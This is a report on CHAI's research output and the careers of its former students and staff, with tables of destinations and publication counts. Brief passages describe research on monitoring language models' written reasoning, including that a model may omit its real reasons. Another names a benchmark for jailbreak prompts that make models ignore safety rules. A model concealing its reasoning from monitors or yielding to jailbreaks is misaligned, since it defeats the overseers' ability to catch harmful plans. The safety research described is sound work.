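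Testing existing systems is usually much cheaper than training new ones. Gleave's attackers, for example, played against programs that other researchers had already trained. Dan Hendrycks's work on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, is another example. Russell listed two of Hendrycks's benchmark papers from 2021. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* used multiple-choice questions from dozens of school, university and professional subjects to test language models, which are systems that predict and produce text. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, which Andrew Critch co-wrote, tested how well such models could predict people's moral judgments.

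A good benchmark needs careful choices about what to measure and a large set of reliable questions. A university group can make one without training a large model, and companies can then use it to test models the group could never afford to build. Benchmarks gave Hendrycks a way to work on the systems companies were developing, though most of CHAI's theory was about simpler, idealized machines.

The limits on computing also affected what students learned. A student could become very good at designing experiments or testing finished systems, but would have had little chance to train one of the largest models, an experience mostly available at companies.

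### Did the work move from theory to experiments?

CHAI's two progress reports show roughly what the students worked on. The first highlights 20 technical papers from 2016 to 2020. In the second, which covers July 2020 to the end of 2021, Russell counted 54 papers. Of these, he named 43 research papers, not counting theses, book chapters and articles for general readers.

The table below sorts papers by their main contribution. Many could fit more than one category. For example, a paper with both proofs and simulations counts as theory if the proofs are the main result. The two columns on the right include only papers whose first-listed author was one of the 27 doctoral students. For the earlier period, these columns are based on the full publication list in the 2020 report instead of the 20 highlights.

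| Main contribution | 2020 report, highlights | 2022 report, all papers | 2020 report, student-led | 2022 report, student-led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory and formal models | 8 | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| Human behavior and working with people | 7 | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Machine learning methods and experiments | 4 | 24 | 11 | 12 |
| Ethics, policy and broad arguments | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 43 | 34 | 18 |

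In the first two columns, machine learning rises from 20 percent of the papers to 56 percent, which exaggerates the change. Russell chose the 2020 highlights largely to explain CHAI's new model of AI, so they included a lot of theory. The 2022 list is much less selective and includes several machine learning papers from Pieter Abbeel's wider research group.

The student-led papers are a fairer comparison. Machine learning was the main contribution of 32 percent of them in the first report and 67 percent (12 of 18) in the second. Hendrycks led four of those 12. The 2020 report's publication list has none of his work, although he was already at Berkeley, so part of the increase came from CHAI deciding to count him. Without his papers, the later share is 8 of 14, or 57 percent, which is still a large increase.

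Work on human behavior was the main contribution of 41 percent of the student-led papers in the first report and 17 percent in the second. Theory fell only from 21 percent to 17 percent, and stayed at 21 percent excluding Hendrycks's papers. The students seem to have moved toward machine learning mainly from research on people rather than from theory, though the numbers are small and another reader might classify several papers differently.

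Turnover at the center probably explains much of this. Jaime Fisac and Dorsa Sadigh led half of the 14 earlier papers on people, and both had finished their doctorates by 2020. Griffiths had also left Berkeley.

The center also had a reason to want more experiments. Russell wrote in 2020 that most AI researchers were unlikely to adopt CHAI's approach until they saw convincing evidence that it worked in practice. He suggested trying it in products such as recommender systems and digital assistants. But many of the later machine learning papers dealt instead with more general problems, such as how to train AI systems efficiently or make image recognition more reliable. Working on them gave students skills useful throughout AI, but most of the papers did little to test whether a machine that is uncertain about people's preferences is safer.

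## Where did the people who left by the end of 2021 go?

Seven doctoral students, one postdoc and two research engineers had left CHAI by 31 December 2021. Six of the ten went first to universities and four to companies. Only two, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Rohin Shah, went straight into jobs that were clearly about AI safety, and both were still doing such work in 2026.

In the table below, a job counts as AI safety work only if a source describes the work as meant to prevent serious harm from AI or to make AI systems pursue what people want. Jobs that mainly support such research also count. "Partly" means safety was one of several subjects, or the work dealt with a narrower kind of safety, such as making robots move safely around people. "Unclear" means no source describes the work well enough to tell. A person's earlier research at CHAI does not count.

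| Person | First destination | AI safety? | Latest known post | AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | Stanford, assistant professor | Partly | Same | Partly |
| Jaime Fisac | Waymo, research scientist | Unclear | Princeton, assistant professor | Partly |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | MIT, assistant professor | Yes | MIT, associate professor | Yes |
| Rohin Shah | DeepMind, research scientist | Yes | Google DeepMind, head of AGI safety and alignment | Yes |
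| Thanard Kurutach | Cruise, research scientist or engineer | Unclear | Unknown | Unclear |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | Cornell Tech, postdoc | Partly | Hortus AI, chief executive | Unclear |
| Vael Gates | Stanford, postdoc | Unclear | FAR AI, head of community | Yes |
| Karthika Mohan (postdoc) | Oregon State, assistant professor | Partly | Same | Partly |
| Cody Wild (engineer) | Google Research | Unclear | Google, research software engineer | Unclear |
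| Steven Wang (engineer) | ETH Zurich, master's student | Unclear | Unknown | Unclear |

Hadfield-Menell's and Shah's current posts come from sources published in 2025 and 2026. For the others, the latest record is CHAI's people page, which is partly out of date. It still lists Hadfield-Menell as an assistant professor, although MIT promoted him in July 2025. It also lists Kurutach at Cruise, a self-driving car company. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024 and later absorbed the company, so Kurutach's current employer is unknown. Wang completed the master's degree in 2023, and CHAI lists no later job.

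### How the shares changed

| | Doctoral students, first destination | Doctoral students, late 2026 | All ten, first destination | All ten, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Employer** | | | | |
| University | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Company | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Nonprofit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unknown | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **AI safety work** | | | | |
| Yes | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Partly | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Unclear | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

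The number of the ten at universities fell from six to four, but nobody is known to have given up a professorship. Gilbert and Gates had fixed-term research posts, and Wang was a student, so all three would have had to move on anyway. Fisac moved from Waymo to Princeton. The four who became professors were all still professors in their latest records.

Three of the four who went first to companies joined businesses with the same parent, since Waymo, DeepMind and Google all belong to Alphabet.

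The share of doctoral students clearly working on AI safety rose from 29 to 43 percent because one of them, Gates, moved to FAR AI, an AI safety nonprofit founded by Adam Gleave. Gates's earlier post at Stanford might also have counted as safety work. CHAI (2021) announced that Gates would work there on an ethnography of how AI researchers think and work, but did not say whether it would cover their views on safety.

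The narrower definition of a CHAI student counts only those advised by a faculty investigator, which leaves Hadfield-Menell, Shah, Kurutach and Gates. Two of the four took clear safety jobs first, and three had one according to the latest records. This looks much better than three in seven, but only because it leaves out Sadigh, Fisac and Gilbert.

The answer for Sadigh depends on the rule. One of her papers from Stanford uses a model from behavioral economics to help robots predict the actions of people who misjudge risks. Another studies how to reduce congestion when self-driving cars and human drivers share the road. Russell considered the second an early example of interaction between many people and many AI systems, which he thought could end in catastrophe if the systems were uncoordinated. He also reported in 2020 that she was co-director of Stanford's AI safety center. He would probably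 have answered "yes" for her, but someone who cared only about losing control of very capable machines might have answered "no".

Fisac is a similar case. At Princeton he set out to develop ways for drones, self-driving cars and home robots to keep learning around people without breaking safety limits. He hoped this would also help with the long-term problem. If both he and Sadigh count as working on AI safety, the latest share of doctoral students doing so is five in seven.

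The "unclear" group is harder to interpret. At Cornell Tech, Gilbert planned to build a community of researchers who study the political economy of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards. That work is partly about preventing harm, but for his present job CHAI lists only his title and the name Hortus AI, presumably a company. Kurutach and Wild may have worked on making cars or software safe, or on something else.

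### Is anyone missing from CHAI's list?

CHAI's list of alumni leaves out some staff. Noor Brody, an operations assistant, is not on it, although Russell reported in 2022 that Brody had become a data engineer at SimpleLab. Rosie Campbell, the assistant director who joined in 2017, is also missing, although she is no longer among the current staff. The list does include Caroline Jeanmaire, who ran partnerships until 2021 and went on to a doctorate in public policy at Oxford.

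It is harder to tell whether any researchers are missing. Alex Gunning is not on the people page, but there is no record of whether or when Gunning left. Six researchers were first authors on papers that Russell highlighted in 2020 but are not among the listed alumni: Andreea Bobu, Nishant Desai, Hong Jun Jeon, Dhruv Malik, Sören Mindermann and Sid Reddy. Some of them may have been undergraduates, interns or students in an investigator's wider lab, so they can't simply be added to the ten.

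All seven doctoral students in the table completed their degrees. CHAI could easily have left out a student who quit, and that student might not have wanted to be on the page. The results above therefore apply to people who finished and whom CHAI chose to list, and may look better than those for everyone who started.

### Correcting the 2022 count and the dates

In 2022 Russell counted six students who had completed PhDs, and gave their destinations as DeepMind, MIT, Cornell Tech, Stanford, Oregon State and Cruise. The count should be five, because the Oregon State job was Mohan's, and she had finished a postdoc, according to another part of the report. The error was probably careless wording.

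The sources also differ on when Hadfield-Menell finished. CHAI's people page gives 2020, the year Russell had expected him to graduate. In May 2021, Imbue's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT* (2021) described him as having "recently finished". On 8 June, Filan (2021) introduced him on a podcast as a graduating student who would join MIT that summer. Five days later, CHAI's *Two New AXRP Episodes* (2021) called him a current MIT professor.

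Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, is dated summer 2021, and Russell put its publication in August. His MIT chair took effect on 1 July, according to MIT EECS's *Five in EECS Appointed to Career Development Professorships*. So he started the job at about the time he finished his doctorate, which he had begun eight years earlier. When CHAI congratulated him, it said he had published the thesis in "the journal Artificial Intelligence", apparently mistaking the last words of the title for a journal's name.

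He may not have spent the planned year at Facebook. In September 2020, Russell described him as about to start there as a research scientist, but neither MIT's later summary of his career nor Filan's introduction mentions it. If he did go, it was before he completed his doctorate, so the table gives MIT as his first destination.

Russell's two reports give different dates for when Fisac became a professor. The September 2020 report says he had just completed a year at Waymo and had already started at Princeton, while the 2022 report gives July 2021. The earlier report is more likely to be right, because it described a job he held at the time and its dates are consistent: a PhD in 2019 (rather than 2018, the year given on the people page), a year at Waymo and a professorship from 2020.

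The disagreements about Kurutach are smaller. The people page gives two end dates for the doctorate, and 2021 is more likely because Berkeley published the thesis that year. CHAI announced that Kurutach would be a research engineer at Cruise, but Russell later wrote "research scientist".

### Hadfield-Menell: from assistance games to an MIT group

Russell's claim that no major university had hired anyone on the basis of a job talk like Hadfield-Menell's covers only talks about both misalignment and CHAI's own model of AI. Very few people could have given such a talk, because the model was only a few years old and most of the people who had worked on it were at Berkeley.

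The hire is still some evidence of the subject's standing. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell said he wrote his first assistance-game paper partly to understand the limits on people's ability to communicate their goals to advanced systems. He thought an argument of that kind could not have got through peer review in 2015. About five years later, a leading department hired him after he gave a talk on misalignment. This was the kind of acceptance Open Philanthropy had hoped for, though one appointment can't show that opinion had changed across the whole field.

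Besides the assistance game and the off switch, his dissertation covers what happens when a machine optimizes a measure that leaves out some of what a person cares about. Suppose a news service divides 50 units of effort between attracting clicks, x, and checking facts, y, and its value to readers is √x + √y. It starts with x = 1 and y = 49, which is worth 1 + 7 = 8. If a machine maximizes clicks alone, the value at first rises, reaching 5 + 5 = 10 when the effort is evenly divided. But the machine keeps going until x = 50 and y = 0, which is worth about 7.1, less than at the start.

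Hadfield-Menell and Simon Zhuang found general conditions under which any fixed, incomplete measure eventually does this kind of damage, and the losses can be arbitrarily large. One remedy is for people to keep revising the measure. In the example, the readers would have to change the machine's instructions when x and y are about equal. This works only if they notice in time and can still change what the machine is doing.

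Hadfield-Menell told Filan that his theory of assistance games is "first and foremost" a tool for analysis, and that building current AI systems around it would not meaningfully reduce the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. He thought the available methods for tracking a machine's uncertainty were too weak for systems capable enough to pose such a threat. He considered the theory mainly useful for helping researchers identify problems worth solving, above all how to estimate uncertainty about what people want.

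He has since worked on that problem at MIT. *Humility by Design*, from Schmidt Sciences, the funder of one of his fellowships, describes a method called GOOD, or Goals from Open-Ended Dialogue. An AI assistant using it tracks how unsure it is about a user's goals and asks questions before acting. The Algorithmic Alignment Group, which he runs, lists a 2025 paper, *Open-Universe Assistance Games*. Its authors include Bobu, one of the first authors who are missing from CHAI's alumni list.

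The group no longer works only on CHAI's ideas. Its other papers from 2025 deal with video deepfakes and managing the risks of AI models that anyone can download. His MIT page, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, also lists research on the inner workings of AI systems and on how society can oversee them.

MIT EECS's *Department of EECS announces 2025 promotions and appointments* (2025) records his promotion to associate professor without tenure from 1 July 2025. At MIT he has taught a seminar on AI alignment and a course on AI and society, and has advised policymakers. From 2020 to 2024 he also held a senior post at Preamble AI, which sells AI safety services. His academic job did not keep him out of industry or policy, though much of his time must have gone to ordinary teaching, including introductory programming and robotics.

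CHAI deserves some of the credit for this career, but other funders paid for part of it. In his dissertation, he thanks the center along with Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, two fellowships and several government programs. He also helped train other students while he was at Berkeley. Filan said that long conversations with him early in the doctorate shaped Filan's own thinking about research on extreme risks from AI. This supports Russell's report that students learned a lot from one another.

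### Shah: from a newsletter to leading a company's safety team

Shah was well known in the field before he left Berkeley. As a student he started the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly digest of new research. By September 2020 it had more than 1,700 subscribers and a Mandarin edition, and its team of 12 had summarized almost 1,500 papers. The newsletter gave him an unusually broad knowledge of the subject, which was good preparation for deciding what a team should work on.

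Shah's dissertation was about learning human preferences from the state of the world, whereas most methods learn from what people do or say. He and his colleagues showed that a machine can do this because people have already shaped their surroundings to suit themselves. For example, an unbroken vase in a busy room suggests that people have been taking care not to knock it over. A robot can infer that it should do the same, even if nobody has mentioned the vase.

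He joined DeepMind as a research scientist after finishing in 2020. In a 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin introduced him as head of AGI (artificial general intelligence) alignment and safety at Google DeepMind and called him one of the more influential people to have come out of the AI safety community.

Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe his team as the company's main group working directly on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI. Much of its research is about supervising language models, many of which write out their reasoning before they answer. A model can sometimes leave out its real reasons, but on a hard task it may be unable to reach the answer without writing down the important steps, which gives a monitor that reads them a chance to catch a harmful plan. The team tested this argument in experiments and is also preparing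 for future models whose reasoning people may not be able to read.

The team used to avoid the everyday problems of Gemini, Google's main AI model, because it thought they took a lot of effort and were a poor guide to the risks from much more advanced systems. It now believes today's models are probably similar enough to the ones that will speed up AI research for progress to carry over. It therefore works closely with the Gemini developers to get its methods into the product. For example, it helped install probes, which examine a model's internal activity for signs of misuse.

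None of the work in this summary uses assistance games, and very little of it resembles Shah's dissertation. He seems to have left Berkeley with a broad knowledge of the field and experience in choosing research problems, rather than a particular theory. Hadfield-Menell, by contrast, has kept developing the theory he helped invent.

Shah's view of the danger from AI has changed less than his research. In 2019 he thought AI would probably turn out safe without extra intervention. According to a summary of Wiblin's 2026 interview with him, he still sees no particularly compelling argument that AI systems will by default end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's.

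His position gives him access to models that no university could afford to train, but it limits what he can change. He told Wiblin that a company has to produce a single model that meets perhaps a hundred requirements, and that a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly make the model worse at meeting the others. A professor can publish a method without solving that problem, but a company then has to decide whether to use it.

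Shah's team at Google also advised on more than 70 outside pieces of work in the two years to July 2026. He and Farquhar say their impression is that the team also helped persuade other companies to keep their models' reasoning readable, but many other organizations argued for the same thing.

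## What became of the students still enrolled at the end of 2021?

Counting only the students who had finished by the end of 2021 would leave out everyone who is likely to have chosen Berkeley because of CHAI. Seven of the 27 doctoral students had finished by then, and all seven had very probably applied before the center opened. The other 20 were still enrolled, except perhaps Alex Gunning, and about 18 of them started after the launch.

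Of these 20, four have since moved to nonprofits, four to companies and one into independent research. At least six of these nine work on AI safety, and none was at a university in the latest records. In September 2026 CHAI still listed another ten as students, although several have probably finished. There is no record of what Gunning did next.

### Two students missing from CHAI's list

The group was slightly larger than CHAI's people page suggests. *CHAI Progress Report May 2022 – May 2023* (Russell, 2023) names four students who had recently completed their doctorates: Adam Gleave, Michael Dennis, Paria Rashidinejad and Andrea Bajcsy. The people page lists neither Rashidinejad nor Bajcsy among its students or alumni, so the count of 27 excludes them both.

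Anyone who finished a doctorate by spring 2023 was almost certainly enrolled at the end of 2021, and Rashidinejad had already published a paper with Russell in 2020. Adding Rashidinejad and Bajcsy brings this group to 22 and the total to 29. CHAI's pages accounted for 22 students in autumn 2020, and adding these two makes 24, close to Russell's count of about 25 at the time.

Russell's list is also incomplete, since it leaves out Smitha Milli and Dan Hendrycks, whose time as students ended in 2022 according to CHAI. His previous report covered the period up to December 2021 and this one began in May 2022, so they may be missing because they finished in between.

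### Where they went

The table covers the 12 people CHAI no longer lists as doctoral students. Jobs count as AI safety work under the same rule used for people who left earlier.

| Person | Doctorate | Latest known post | Type of work | AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Gleave | Completed, 2022 or 2023 | FAR.AI, co-founder and chief executive | Founder or nonprofit | Yes |
| Dan Hendrycks | Probably completed, 2022 | Center for AI Safety, director | Founder or nonprofit | Yes |
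| Daniel Filan | Unclear | MATS, research manager | Founder or nonprofit | Yes |
| Lawrence Chan | Unclear | METR, member of technical staff | Founder or nonprofit | Yes |
| Sam Toyer | Probably completed, 2024 | OpenAI, model safety team | AI company safety team | Yes |
| Scott Emmons | Completed, 2023 or later | Independent; previously Google DeepMind | Independent | Yes |
| Michael Dennis | Completed, 2023 | Google DeepMind, researcher | Other company work | Unclear |
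| Smitha Milli | Completed, 2022 | Meta, research scientist | Other company work | Partly |
| Olivia Watkins | Probably completed, 2024 | OpenAI, member of technical staff | Other company work | Unclear |
| Andrea Bajcsy | Completed, 2022 or 2023 | Carnegie Mellon, professor | University | Unclear |
| Paria Rashidinejad | Completed, 2022 or 2023 | Berkeley, postdoc | University | Unclear |
| Alex Gunning | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear |

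Most of these positions are listed only on CHAI's people page, and some of its entries are old. CHAI and FAR.AI's *Scott Emmons* both give Emmons's employer as Google DeepMind, but in MATS's *Scott Emmons*, a profile in his own words, he describes that job as his most recent one and himself as independent. CHAI also still lists Rashidinejad as a research fellow. That entry is probably out of date too, because CHAI's fellowships last at most three years and Rashidinejad was already a postdoc by May 2023.

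The whole group of 22 divides as follows.

| Latest record | People |
|---|---|
| Founder or nonprofit | 4 |
| AI company safety team | 1 |
| Other company work | 3 |
| University | 2 |
| Independent | 1 |
| Still on CHAI's list of students | 10 |
| Unknown | 1 |

Eleven people have a known current job, and six of those jobs are clearly in AI safety. The share working at universities is much lower than among the earlier doctoral students, four out of seven of whom took their first job at a university. The share would be slightly higher if it counted first jobs instead of current ones, because Milli held a postdoc before joining Meta.

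### The company jobs

Only Toyer is on a team whose name shows that it works on safety. As a student, he was interested in machines that can infer their owners' preferences and act on them. Watkins also went to OpenAI, but CHAI does not name her team. Her doctoral research was about better ways for people to supervise AI agents and pass on their knowledge to them. OpenAI could use that skill to make a model safer or more useful, so her research topic doesn't show whether she works on safety.

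Dennis is hard to classify for a similar reason. At CHAI he mainly worked on unsupervised environment design, in which software automatically generates complex, challenging situations for an AI system to train in. The aim is for the system to cope later with unfamiliar situations designed by people. Dennis saw this as a way to get better assurances about how a system will behave. But a system that copes well with unfamiliar situations is also more capable, and a company would want that whether or not it cared about safety.

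Milli works in a research group called AI & Society at Meta, which runs the kind of social network that Russell had criticized for maximizing engagement. Milli measures the effects of systems that keep adjusting to their users, and looks for objectives that would be better for society. In 2023 Russell listed a paper by Milli and Micah Carroll on the emotional and political effects of Twitter's ranking algorithm. The entry in the table is "partly" because the harm from such systems is real but narrower than losing control of very capable machines.

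Emmons worked on safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In his MATS profile, he says he established that monitoring a model's written reasoning is a substantial defense when the model has to reason to misbehave. Rohin Shah's team, also at DeepMind, studied the same question. Emmons also developed StrongREJECT, a benchmark for "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. He lists OpenAI, Amazon and the US and UK AI safety institutes among its users.

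He can't have been at Google DeepMind for long. He was still guiding an intern's work on assistance games at CHAI around 2024, and he had left the company by the end of 2025.

### Chan and Filan at nonprofits

Chan first worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, where he studied how to make neural networks more reliable and understand what happens inside them. By January 2023 he had moved to METR, then called ARC Evals, which tests what AI models can do and how they behave.

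Filan is a research manager at MATS, a program that pairs people entering AI safety with experienced mentors. He had done similar work for years, including the AI X-risk Research Podcast, which he started in December 2020. On it he interviews researchers about a paper and how it might reduce existential risk. According to Russell, the first three episodes featured Andrew Critch, Shah and Gleave, all from CHAI. Filan's job counts as safety work because it supports other people's safety research, although he may now do little research himself.

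### Who finished the doctorate?

Six of the 12 definitely completed a PhD: the four Russell named in 2023, plus Emmons and Milli. CHAI gives end dates for Hendrycks, Toyer and Watkins without saying they graduated. All three very probably did, since most of the other former students with end dates have degrees.

Based on the start and finish years CHAI gives, Hendrycks took roughly four years, Milli and Watkins five, Gleave and Toyer six, and Dennis seven. The average is five and a half years, at the lower end of what the department considers normal. It will rise if some of the ten whom CHAI still lists are in fact still working on their degrees.

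Nobody in the group is confirmed to have dropped out, but three may have. One is Chan, whose entry among CHAI's alumni describes him as pursuing a PhD while working at METR and gives only one date for his time as a student, 2023. In May 2023 Russell still listed Chan's papers under graduate students, several months after Chan had started at METR, so Chan may have stayed enrolled for some time.

Filan's entry has no dates and still lists him as a student. He had probably started by 2016, which would put him in at least his eleventh year by now, so he has almost certainly finished or left. Gunning is the third case, with neither a degree nor a departure on record.

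If Hendrycks, Toyer and Watkins all graduated, at most three of the 12 left without a degree. CHAI kept Chan and Filan on its alumni list without claiming that they had graduated, which is mildly reassuring about the rest of its records. But Gunning is not on the list, so other students who left early could also be missing.

### The ten whom CHAI still lists as students

Arnaud Fickinger and Rachel Freedman started in fall 2019 and would now be in their eighth year. Carroll, Cassidy Laidlaw, Alyssa Li Dayan (now listed by CHAI as Aly Lidayan), Jessy Lin and Yuxi Liu started in 2020 and would be in their seventh. Niklas Lauffer, Anand Siththaranjan and Hanlin Zhu started in 2021 and would be in their sixth. The seven who started in 2019 and 2020 are therefore past the normal length of a Berkeley doctorate.

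Some of them may be taking longer, but the entries are out of date. CHAI still describes Siththaranjan as a second-year student and Lauffer as "starting in Fall 2021". Fickinger's entry lists a current visiting post at Facebook AI, although the company changed its name to Meta in 2021. A count of CHAI's current students based on the page would probably be too high.

Freedman also describes herself as a doctoral student at CHAI on her own website, though the text is undated.

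Four of the ten appear in the 2023 report, which shows that they were still doing research then:

- Carroll joined the first group of fellows at Berkeley's AI Policy Hub, to turn research on recommender systems into information that policymakers could use.
- Freedman and Oliver Daniels-Koch won a workshop award for a paper on how machines should learn from people with different kinds of expertise.
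- Lauffer was first author of a paper with Carroll, Dennis, Russell and a fifth researcher on how little the members of a team need to know in order to coordinate well.
- Zhu worked with Rashidinejad, Russell and others on learning from data that has already been collected, without further trial and error.

These ten make up 45 percent of the group, so they could change the results a great deal. Six of the 22, or 27 percent, clearly work on AI safety now. If all ten took safety jobs and nobody else changed jobs, the share would be 73 percent. The more favorable figure, six of the 11 with known jobs, could also be misleading. People who work in AI safety are more likely to stay in touch with CHAI, which makes it easier for the center to keep their entries up to date.

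### How FAR.AI began

CHAI (2020) hoped to encourage new research centers on AI risk at other universities by keeping in touch with professors there, and named Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford, Jaime Fisac at Princeton and Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT. The students who came after these three started organizations outside universities instead.

Gleave and Emmons both helped found FAR.AI, originally the Fund for Alignment Research, while they were still students. It has three possible starting dates. In a grant notice, Open Philanthropy mentions earlier support for the fund in October 2021. On his CV, Gleave dates his job as chief executive from January 2022. The fund launched publicly on 6 July 2022, when *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research (We're hiring!)* (Gleave, 2022) advertised for research engineers and communication specialists.

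Gleave chose to start a nonprofit after working in industry. Before his doctorate he spent most of a year at a hedge fund, where he devised a strategy for trading futures. As a student he did two internships at DeepMind, in 2019 and 2021. The first led to a paper on how to compare reward functions, which he wrote with Dennis, Russell and two DeepMind researchers.

The founders of the Fund for Alignment Research said they started it because many academic and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but had no good way to hire them, and many talented people who wanted to work on AI safety had no easy way into the field. The fund would employ these people to help the researchers.

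This was very close to what BERI had been doing for CHAI since 2017. *Do any AI alignment orgs hire remotely?*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, describes the new fund as a way to help researchers, mainly academics, by hiring contractors. The fund's members came from CHAI and other university groups, including Jacob Steinhardt's at Berkeley and David Krueger's at Cambridge. Gleave and Emmons had been students at a center that relied on an outside nonprofit for engineers, and they built another nonprofit to serve more researchers.

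Open Philanthropy made an early grant of $425,800 to the fund for projects on misalignment in language models led by Ethan Perez, who planned to hire and supervise four engineers. Another early grant provided $463,693 over 18 months for his projects. Under this arrangement, Perez chose the research and could hire through the fund.

Some of CHAI's own work continued at FAR.AI, so the same paper can count as the output of both organizations. Steven Wang, Gleave and Toyer released a library of imitation learning algorithms in 2019. With Emmons and others, they described it in a 2022 paper that appears both in CHAI's 2023 report and on FAR.AI's website. Russell also presented the attack on Go programs as CHAI research. Gleave, Dennis and Kellin Pelrine, who is now FAR.AI's head of technology for frontier safety, were among those who worked on it.

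### From hiring service to research institute

The organization soon did more than supply staff. By October 2023, it was taking on research that needed too many resources for academia but was not ready for a business to sell, according to Pour in *Scaling AI safety research w/ Adam Gleave (CEO, FAR AI)*. In a late 2023 update, Gleave reported 12 staff and 13 academic papers.

FAR.AI now also tries to get its methods into use. *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit* describes a process that starts with in-house research. FAR.AI then uses events and grants to encourage other researchers to develop the ideas, tests the best ones on models nearly as large as the leading companies', and works with companies and governments to put them into practice. It also tests companies' models before release and publishes safety rankings of models. These are the organization's own descriptions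 of its plans and services, so they are better evidence of its aims than of its success.

FAR.AI has grown considerably. Besides technical staff, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI* listed 11 people in leadership and operations in mid-2026, nearly as many as the whole staff in late 2023.

Its funding has grown even more. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, donors committed more than $30 million during 2025, within four years of the two students' organization starting. Open Philanthropy, the main funder of their old center, made three known grants to the university for CHAI, which originally came to about $17.1 million over ten years. The comparison is rough, because the new commitments may also cover several years.

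That funder, now Coefficient Giving, is also one of FAR.AI's main supporters, so the organization's growth is not fully independent evidence that other people value what CHAI taught. FAR.AI's other large supporters include Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum.

FAR.AI employs other people from CHAI. Vael Gates, one of the seven earlier graduates, is its head of community. Chris Cundy, a former CHAI intern who worked with Russell and Filan, is on its technical staff. Gleave also sits on the board of METR, where Chan works. These connections could help a student find a first job, but they also mean that several of the safety jobs in the table belong to one small network.

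### The Center for AI Safety

Hendrycks co-founded and directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. His main advisers were CHAI affiliates, so CHAI deserves less credit for his organization than for Gleave's.

The Center for AI Safety (2026) describes its purpose as reducing "societal-scale risks" from AI, a phrase broad enough to include both accidents with very capable systems and deliberate misuse. In June 2026 it appointed Rochelle Nadhiri, a former executive at Robinhood and Meta, as head of public engagement, and said this was part of a continuing expansion. Her job is to explain technical safety research to people outside the field.

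CHAI had relied mainly on Russell's books and lectures to reach the public, but a nonprofit can hire a specialist to do it full time.

### Why did so few go to universities?

The founders, Gleave and his colleagues, gave the clearest account from within the group. They thought that academics had good ideas for projects but lacked the means to hire people for them. Gleave had already written in his 2020 careers guide that universities were a poor place to learn engineering. BERI's hiring of CHAI's engineers was a reason to agree. Becoming a professor doesn't help a researcher whose main problem is a shortage of engineers and computing power.

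The kind of research mattered too. Students could work out the off-switch game with pencil and paper, but Emmons's later work on monitoring a model's reasoning required language models that reason well, and companies own the best of these. A nonprofit with $30 million can afford much larger experiments than a new professor can, though not the largest.

Companies and nonprofits could also offer some of what the students had liked about CHAI, including a shared sense of purpose and what CHAI called "fostering high-value disagreement". A new professor might be the only person in a department working on AI safety, whereas nearly all of a researcher's colleagues at FAR.AI or METR would share that interest. FAR.AI now advertises "room to take risks" and help with funding and communications, which suggests it thinks researchers lack these things elsewhere.

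The job market may explain where the students went as much as their own preferences do. Sadigh finished in 2017 and Fisac by 2019, when there were few safety teams to join and FAR.AI did not exist. Russell wrote that the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off a "competitive sprint" among large technology companies, startups and researchers. Gleave and Chan were already at nonprofits by January 2023. Dennis, Emmons, Toyer and Watkins finished in 2023 or later, and all four went to Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Four people are too few to establish a trend, but the timing fits a change in demand. CHAI's students had spent years studying how machines learn from human feedback and demonstrations, and companies were beginning to need those skills for their main products.

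The founders' reasons may not apply to the students who joined companies. Someone can choose OpenAI for its models, its pay, its safety team or a wish to live near friends, and we can't tell which from the job title. Universities were still interested in people from CHAI, since Carnegie Mellon hired Bajcsy as a professor. Some of the ten whom CHAI still lists may also become professors. Students who want a professorship have a reason to stay longer and publish more before they apply, so the first to leave may have been the least interested in academic jobs.

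## How well did doctoral training work as a way to build a safety workforce?

Doctoral training at CHAI produced some very good safety researchers, but slowly and in small numbers. Of the 29 known doctoral students who were there before 2022, nine clearly work on AI safety, according to the latest records. A skeptic could object that the training took too long, produced too few researchers, or taught them the wrong things. The hardest objection to answer is that they would have worked on safety anyway.

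### Was a doctorate too slow?

CHAI gives both a start and an end year for 13 former doctoral students.

| Years from entry to departure | Students |
|---|---|
| 4 | Hendrycks, Kurutach |
| 5 | Fisac, Gates, Milli, Sadigh, Watkins |
| 6 | Gilbert, Gleave, Shah, Toyer |
| 7 | Dennis, Hadfield-Menell |

The median is five years and the mean about five and a half. Both are probably a little low. Fisac, Hadfield-Menell and Kurutach each seem to have finished a year later than CHAI's page shows. Correcting their dates raises the median to six, though it goes back to five if Gleave finished in 2022, as he says. The table also leaves out everyone who is still enrolled. If the ten pre-2022 students whom CHAI still lists are still working on their degrees, the median for all 23 will be at least six.

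Applications are also due most of a year before the program starts, so a person who decides to enter the field through a doctorate becomes available for a permanent job six or seven years later.

AI changed a great deal in that time, in ways that a student choosing a thesis topic in 2018 could not have planned for. Gleave and Milli started in autumn 2017, in the first intake that could have applied because of the center. OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022, about when Gleave and Milli were leaving. By May 2023 Russell was citing estimates that GPT-4 had more than 600 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns.

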